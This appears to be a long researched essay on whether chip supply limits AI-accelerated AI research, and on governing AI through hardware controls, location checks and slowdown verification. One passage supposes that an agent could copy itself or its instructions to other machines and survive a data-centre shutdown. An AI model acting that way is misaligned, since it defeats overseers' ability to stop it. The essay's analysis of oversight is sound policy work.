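The third loop adds chip factories. Agents could help engineers plan and run them, but AI's clearest contribution so far is revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how better AI brings a developer more revenue, which pays for more chips, which improve its AI. A chip factory takes so long to build that one started today would probably make no chips before late 2028.

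### Why better software still needs chips

The software loop can run on existing hardware because a developer can copy a better algorithm to every chip it has. If agents find a way to halve the arithmetic needed for each token, the same chips can run roughly twice as many agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a fixed stock of chips that does more research as the software improves. However, the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments.

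Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works by reading its code, so they have to run experiments in which they train models with it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products.

Agents compete with these experiments for chips. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

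Better judgment can make some experiments unnecessary. A researcher who can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one test of the large model. According to Playtech.ro, Google DeepMind's researchers have also built a system called Dream-RSI, which turns records of agents' past searches into simulators. Agents can then try thousands of search strategies without repeating every computationally demanding experiment. The amount of computing power saved depends on how accurate the simulators are.

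### A model of labor and computing power

Economists express the dispute with an equation:

*Y* = [*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

*Y* is research output, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is research labor, whether human or AI. The weight *a* sets how much computing power counts relative to labor. The key parameter, *r*, is at most 1 and sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *r*). Labor and computing power are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

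Suppose *a* is 0.5 and both *C* and *L* start at 1, so output is also 1. If *r* is −1, the equation becomes

*Y* = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*L*)

A hundredfold rise in labor then raises output only to 1.98. As labor grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and output approaches 2. Output can exceed 2 only if the developer gets more chips. Doubling *C* would raise the limit to 4.

As *r* approaches 0, the equation approaches *Y* = *C*^0.5 × *L*^0.5. With computing power fixed, a hundredfold rise in labor then raises output tenfold, and output can keep growing without limit as labor increases. The table adds two other values of *r*, with computing power fixed at 1 in every case.

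| *r* | *σ* | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If *r* is −0.2, labor and computing power are complements, so chips eventually limit research. But output could grow sixfold by the time the developer had used 100 times the labor, and it could never grow more than 32-fold, however much labor was added. For the next few years, how far *r* is below zero therefore matters more than whether it is negative.

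A hundredfold rise in AI labor is plausible. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed set of chips could run 100 times as many agents of the same ability after about 22 months. It would take somewhat longer if the chips were not replaced, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips.

More research output does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries may get harder to make. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this with a second equation:

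speed of improvement = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *Y*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms so far, and *θ* is a constant. Each advance makes the next proportional gain easier if *φ* is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher does. If labor and computing power are substitutes, progress becomes explosive when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. Earlier work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that this condition could hold, though the evidence was mixed. If labor and computing power are complements, *Y* has a ceiling, so progress becomes explosive only when *φ* alone is greater than 1. But if *φ* were that high, a constant number of human researchers would eventually have produced explosive progress without any AI, which Whitfill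 and Wu find fairly implausible. A large temporary speed-up is still possible with complements, as the table shows.

### What companies' spending reveals about substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from how much computing power AI companies bought per researcher. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per researcher. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, and measured how strongly this ratio responded to relative prices.

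Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the first, *C* is the amount of computing power and the estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which makes labor and computing power strong substitutes.

In the second version, *C* is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Chips became much cheaper per operation, but the largest models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labor. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, the scarcer input limits output, so extra labor on a fixed number of experiments would add nothing.

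Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research computing power, so they took one report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training that year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. The equation behind that estimate also has training computing power on both sides, so its close fit to the data is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

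The first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. The lower value makes labor and computing power weak complements. With equal weights, a *σ* of 0.89 would still let unlimited labor raise output more than 300-fold, so computing power would hardly be a bottleneck in practice. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the sample has no case of a company suddenly getting 100 times the labor with the same chips.

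Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

The central unknown is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that better software alone could not produce an explosion. It also cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which rapid automation of both software and hardware research could produce one, even though some tasks resist automation. That route would involve the slower feedback loops.

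Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute over *σ* by asking how much each gain in AI ability helps researchers. They assume that increasing research effort by a given percentage eventually increases algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency raises Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 0.065 points.

By one estimate, each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, an extra point would lead to a little under 0.6 points in the next round, then about a third of a point, and so on until the effect fades. If each point raised productivity by about 15%, it would lead to another full point, and progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

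The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. At 9%, the loop fades, but its rounds still add up to about 2.4 points for every point a developer gains by other means, such as a larger training run. AI could therefore be speeding up research considerably while progress still depends on a growing supply of chips.

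### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had access to test scores for unreleased models, measures of the computing power used for training, records of algorithmic progress, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

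METR plotted the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years of earlier progress in one. Including the newest unreleased models made a difference, since Anthropic's own earlier estimate without them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

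Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also warned that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but considered this number very uncertain. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that use of AI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk, cites timing as part of the argument, since the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the speed-up, but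 METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported even larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people responded quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had also criticised Anthropic's survey evidence for its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

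METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused Anthropic's progress to double in speed. This is hard to reconcile with a strict link between computing power and progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models such a link. In its model, METR's time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2. The model is consistent with Anthropic's speed-up only if computing power for experiments, rather than for training, grew faster.

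But Anthropic's computing power for training kept growing throughout, and its earlier pace of progress had also depended on such growth. METR's assessment therefore does not show whether Anthropic could do without more chips, or how fast it would have advanced with a fixed supply.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that computing power played a larger part. He notes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump cuts the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests something similar about Mythos Preview, but finds no reliable estimate of the computing power behind recent models. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR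 had seen the training figures that Ord lacked, so its view deserves more weight, but readers have to take it on trust.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, experiments or computing power for training would be significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic is unusually well supplied with chips, so the finding may not hold for smaller companies.

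### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that some of them depended on the removed material. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

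Outsiders can partly check the change in slope. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to do so with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% share or the analysis of bottlenecks, which matter most for judging whether a shortage of chips slows research. Much of the evidence they cannot see also had several plausible readings. METR's team disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so another group with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

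Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That danger is real, but the company also chooses which facts the public sees. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just under two, from the company's private figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the August report understated the acceleration overall. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models.

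### Google DeepMind's figures

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up from AI in its own research, in a safety and security report titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an internal index built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training had gone wrong.

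The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before, so progress was about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so DeepMind could not rule out chance. It could not rule out a real speed-up either, because a few months of scores are enough to detect only a large change. A 30% gain also matches the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies may differ, but these figures are not enough to establish that they do.

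Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to increased investment and computing power rather than AI's help with research. That explanation fits a September statement by Logan Kilpatrick, a member of DeepMind's technical staff, that Gemini 4 was Google's largest initial training run so far.

By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving AI much more of the credit. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed the faster development and better performance of Google's models to advances in recursive self-improvement. Google had released several more versions of Gemini by then, so he may have had newer evidence. But neither that article nor Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports a measurement behind the claim, so the October figures are still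 the better evidence, despite their limits. Google has not relied on better software alone. Mathur puts its parent company's expected 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at around $205 billion.

### Two November forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how far AI can improve AI software before chips run short. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

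Ege Erdil, who worked on the earlier estimates of returns to research, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The AI Futures Project gives higher odds for a deadline one year earlier, so the difference in percentages understates the gap between the forecasts.

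Computing power is a major source of the disagreement, but not the only one. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project accepted that experiments would limit research, but assumed that AI researchers with better judgment would learn much more from each one. If so, more and better agents can keep speeding up research on nearly the same chips. Erdil has argued in earlier work that research effort and computing power are complements, so extra AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In the economists' equation, Erdil's view corresponds to an *r* well below zero, while the AI Futures Project's view requires either an *r* close to zero or higher, or AI that learns more from each experiment.

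The dates also imply different feedback loops. The loop that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027 would have to run on chips that are already installed or that existing factories can make. By 2040, there would be time to build several generations of chips and factories.

METR's assessment favours the AI Futures Project's view of the next 12 months, because METR saw no shortage of computing power for experiments severe enough to stop Anthropic's progress. It is much weaker evidence against Erdil's longer-term forecast, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing the whole time. A better test would be to study a developer whose chip supply stopped growing while its agents kept improving. If that developer's research slowed sharply, Erdil's assumption would look much stronger.

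## Controlling AI through control of chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through its hardware, citing four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can keep chips from a particular user, who can't copy them as they could a trained model. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Computing power is also quantifiable, so people can measure, report and check it. Finally, a small number of firms dominate key stages of the supply chain, so a government has few companies to regulate. If computing power has these properties, officials can find out who is developing or using advanced AI, and can influence who builds which systems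 and when.

### How well the four properties hold in late 2026

The largest training runs are the easiest to detect. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws around 100 megawatts, which the local grid operator can hardly overlook. Running agents doesn't require a site like that. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in the chip-time example, take up about 500 gigabytes, so they fit in the 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory on a single server with eight H100s. Such a server fits in an office building, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

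Smuggling is the clearest case of chips reaching people who were meant to be denied them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was as fast as an H100, together they would match about a quarter of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, or 2% of the world's. The estimate comes from a statistical model based on the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviews, says the total depends on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden, and nobody knows which is closer.

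Smugglers usually route chips through a third country. A shell company or distributor in a place such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through purchases by universities.

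Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could also get access by renting time on them abroad, which looked legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

Chips are still fairly easy to count, but limiting their number restricts AI abilities less each year. Suppose export controls leave a country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the country could do the same work with its fewer chips about 11 months later. At the slower rates in *The Price of Progress*, it would need 12 to 17 months. The real delay is longer, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips that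 the country can't buy. Even so, chip controls can delay a country's access to an ability but are a poor way to deny it permanently.

The concentration of suppliers has changed least. It gives governments influence over new chips, but not over the roughly 21 million H100-equivalents that companies had installed by the end of 2025.

### Export licences

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which buyers may receive advanced chips. A foreign-made chip that falls under the US rules remains subject to them after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a company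 headquartered in China, even if the office receiving them is outside China.

A license application shows BIS who is buying what. After delivery, BIS depends on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and occasional overseas inspections. Refusing a license can stop a shipment immediately, but punishing a violation takes years. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shipped machines to a restricted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. BIS's *News and Updates* records the February 2026 settlement, which set a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. By then, the machines had been in China for about four years.

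Governments can also loosen the rules. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The seller had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded a month later that the sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences by late November.

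### The remote access rule

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends the licence system to rented computing power. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. BIS adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

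Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, computing power above a set limit to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

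That equals about 300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which is too few to train a leading model but plenty to run agents. If repairing the web shop's discount code takes one chip about a minute, 300 chips could do more than 400,000 such repairs a day.

Data centres that pool their chips count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between linked sites. But agents don't need linked sites, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres and run separate agents in all of them. An older rule narrows this gap. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says suppliers already needed a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS can also tell a supplier that a particular sale is risky enough to need a licence.

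The rule also covers intermediaries. If a company in Singapore rents chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, the supplier may need a licence. This is the part of the rule most relevant to agents, since selling agents to Chinese customers involves providing them with a model. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and users are exempt.

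BIS relies on the companies to enforce these restrictions. A chip supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that was serving restricted customers before the rule appeared has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. One that doesn't comply risks losing access to future chips.

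A new rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), with an exception for American companies operating there. It also formally abolished an unenforced 2025 framework that would have controlled exports of some models' parameters.

BIS now says that some sales of computing capacity have required a licence since 2023, and it asks companies that read the rules differently to report themselves. Its position may not survive a court challenge in full. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to tell companies that such sales fell outside the export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority.

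### Location verification

An inspector can check whether a chip is still in Malaysia by visiting or by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. In the second method, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal over the internet and times its reply, which contains a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches a server after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. This holds even if part of the signal's route is by radio, which travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because the limit is then at most 1,500 kilometres.

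A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since cables take detours and busy networks add delays, but it is a reason to send an inspector. The test also depends on where the server is. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and real networks would often be slower than that. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, another machine near the server could answer in its place.

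Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and methods that locate a chip electronically, such as timed signals. They judged only physical inspections and timed signals to be accurate, verifiable, secure and repeatable. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The ranking is robust, but a simulation can vary only the factors its designers included, and Feldgoise says that timed signals have serious limitations. CSET's *export controls* page recommends combining timed signals with a small number of inspections.

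Such checks can run often and in many countries, so in principle they could flag a missing shipment within days, while investigators now take months or years. They would not have detected any of the rented computing power, because a chip in Malaysia passes the check even when it serves a customer in Shanghai.

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies or timed signals as checks, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would also make chip companies report credible evidence of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Accepting sworn statements could weaken the law considerably,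 since the shell companies that divert chips would presumably sign them.

On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that leaders needed to include the bill, with minimal changes, in the annual defence package, Eastland reports. As of December 4, congressional leaders had yet to release the final text, and both chambers had yet to vote on it. The package has passed every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes two accompanying measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

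Nvidia has begun tracking chips before the law requires it. At the end of November it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for identifying and locating chips, and would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors, which is probably no more than a few percent of the Nvidia chips in use.

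### Reporting by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows which customer is renting which chips and for how long, and it can pass this on to a government. The remote access rule creates a limited reporting duty. A supplier that uses the exception for American companies in the five high-risk countries must report each transaction by the first business day of the following month, listing the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the type and number of chips, and the destination. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went further and recommended that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner (CNAS, 2025).

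Monthly reports can reveal a new data centre but are much too slow to catch an agent in the middle of a task. They also depend on customers identifying themselves truthfully. A shell company that deceives a chip distributor can also deceive a cloud provider, and a customer can resell its capacity to someone unknown to the provider.

Electricity figures are a useful check on declared chip counts because they are harder to fake. If a data centre has declared 10,000 chips but draws enough power for 30,000, an inspector has a good reason to visit. Even when the power use matches the declaration, it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

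### Caps on development compute

Governments could also limit how much computing power a developer uses to build a model. None of the American measures described above does this.

If a law capped any single training run at 10²⁷ operations, a developer that wanted to reach the cap in 100 days would need about 146,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its rated speed and performing about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Together they would draw roughly 150 megawatts. The developer would file its plans, the cloud provider would confirm how many chips were used and for how many hours, and an inspector could compare the plans and the provider's records with the electricity bill. A company that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, would find it difficult to break the cap in secret, but someone with a hidden stock of chips could do so more easily. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were all in one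 place and each was as fast as an H100, they could finish the same run in about a month.

A fixed cap on training compute also becomes less restrictive every year. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled annually. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations could produce a model that would have needed about nine times as many operations two years earlier. To keep the capability of permitted models steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds each year, and would need a good measurement of algorithmic progress to know whether that was the right amount. Companies hold most of the information needed for that measurement and have little reason to share it.

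It is also hard to decide what counts as development. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing power goes into running the model while it attempts tasks, which from outside looks much like serving customers. A developer could also use a finished model to write training material for the next one. A cap on only the final training run would miss both.

### Cutting off a customer or a data centre

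Cutting off access to chips already in use is the fastest way to control AI through hardware. A cloud provider can suspend an account in minutes, a data centre's owner can switch off the machines, and a court or government can order either to do so. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, a few cloud companies could stop most of both developers' work within a day.

The speed is of little use until someone notices a problem. Noticing took up to three days in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, and months in one of Anthropic's incidents.

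Cutting off a whole developer would also disable the agents of every business that uses its models, so a government would hesitate to do it over one suspicious account. The developer can close just that account, although this doesn't involve chips. Neither measure would affect an open-weight model on somebody's own server. If an agent had already copied itself or its instructions to machines elsewhere, shutting down the original data centre would leave those copies running.

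### What chip controls can and can't do about agents

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts these measures by whether they check where a chip is, who uses it or what they use it for. Timed signals check location, while customer checks and cloud reports cover the user. Governments now require almost no checks on what chips are used for, which is the most important of the three questions for AI agents.

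Chip controls limit how many agents can run and for whom. If a country's companies can get half as many chips, they can run roughly half as many agents at once with the same model and harness. This restricts uses that need many agents, such as running a million of them on AI research or flooding a website with requests, but it does very little to limit the harm that one agent can do. An agent that refunds the wrong 300 customers uses about as much chip time as one that refunds the right 300, and a data centre's records would look the same for both.

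The company that runs a model can see much more of what agents do than a cloud provider that only rents out machines. Anthropic could classify nearly a million tool calls because they passed through its own systems. A cloud provider normally has no such record, and when a customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the customer may hold the only logs. A regulator monitoring agents would therefore need access to the records of model developers and customers, as METR had when it examined Anthropic's transcripts. Control of chips could help a government obtain that access indirectly, if it made keeping such records a condition of receiving chips.

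Chip controls also cannot limit an agent's autonomy. An export licence applies in the same way whether an owner approves each step or lets the agent run all night, and, as auto mode illustrates, a developer can use extra computing power to replace human approval. A shortage of chips might even encourage less supervision, if developers found it easier to save staff time than computing power.

### Cost, state power and rival chips

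The chip industry mainly objects to compulsory tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2026) calls the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushing them into law would undermine global trust in American chips. The claim about feasibility looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that timed signals are feasible and relatively cheap with software alone. Nvidia's decision to make some customers use its own tool also suggests that tracking is feasible.

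The worry about trust is more serious, because a foreign hospital or bank might accept Washington knowing which city its chips are in but would certainly object if Washington could turn them off. The Chip Security Act would not allow that, since it only provides for locating chips. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which operators would need a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would solve the problem of smuggled chips that nobody can recover, but it would also give whoever issued the licences the power to stop a large part of the world's computing.

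Critics object that chip controls concentrate power in the state, which could use them against a company that has offended it as well as against smugglers. Supporters reply that the law can set narrow thresholds, require reasons and allow appeals, and that the alternative leaves the same power with a few unelected companies. The reply is reasonable in principle, but the remote access rule is not an encouraging example. It took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, before the public could comment. It rests on disputed authority and treats as violations some past conduct that BIS's earlier advice had seemed to permit. Congress could fix part of this by defining BIS's powers over rented computing in law, a step Nvidia says it supports.

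Other critics argue that controls push China to build its own chips, and that selling it American ones would keep it dependent. Tang and Tran found no sign that the H200 sales were changing China's drive for self-sufficiency. That weakens the case for selling, but earlier restrictions may be part of why the drive is so strong. CSET's data for 2025 show Chinese toolmakers steadily gaining market share in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, while lithography remains one of their weakest areas. As long as that is true, controls on ASML's machines probably do more to limit China's chip output than controls on finished chips do to encourage it. If Chinese companies learned to make competitive lithography machines, the United States would lose much of its influence over who gets computing power, and any limits would need China's agreement.

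### Verifying a coordinated slowdown

Agreement with China is also central to proposals for a coordinated slowdown. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November 2026 amid public calls for AI companies to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and a country that does so may fear losing much more, so most proposals need several developers and governments to act together. Each would want proof that the others were keeping their promises.

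Chips are the obvious thing to check. Inspectors could start with the sales records of TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, estimate how many AI processors exist, and compare that number with the total that countries declare. They could use timed signals and visits to confirm that the declared chips stay where they should. A large gap between production and declarations would show that someone was hiding chips, even if inspectors didn't know where.

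Inspectors would next have to confirm what the chips were doing. One approach is to restrict or monitor the cables between racks. The largest training runs need fast networks and customers' agents don't, so this would make a large training run impractical without disrupting the agents. It would work less well for reinforcement learning, in which separate racks can make attempts at a task and send back only the results.

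A treaty that limits only the computing power used for AI research could increase the number of agents at work. If a treaty had cut the research share of OpenAI's computing power from about half to 10% in 2025, and OpenAI had used the spare chips to serve customers, it could have run 1.8 times as many agents. People who want a slowdown because they fear what agents already do would also need a limit on inference, which far more businesses would oppose.

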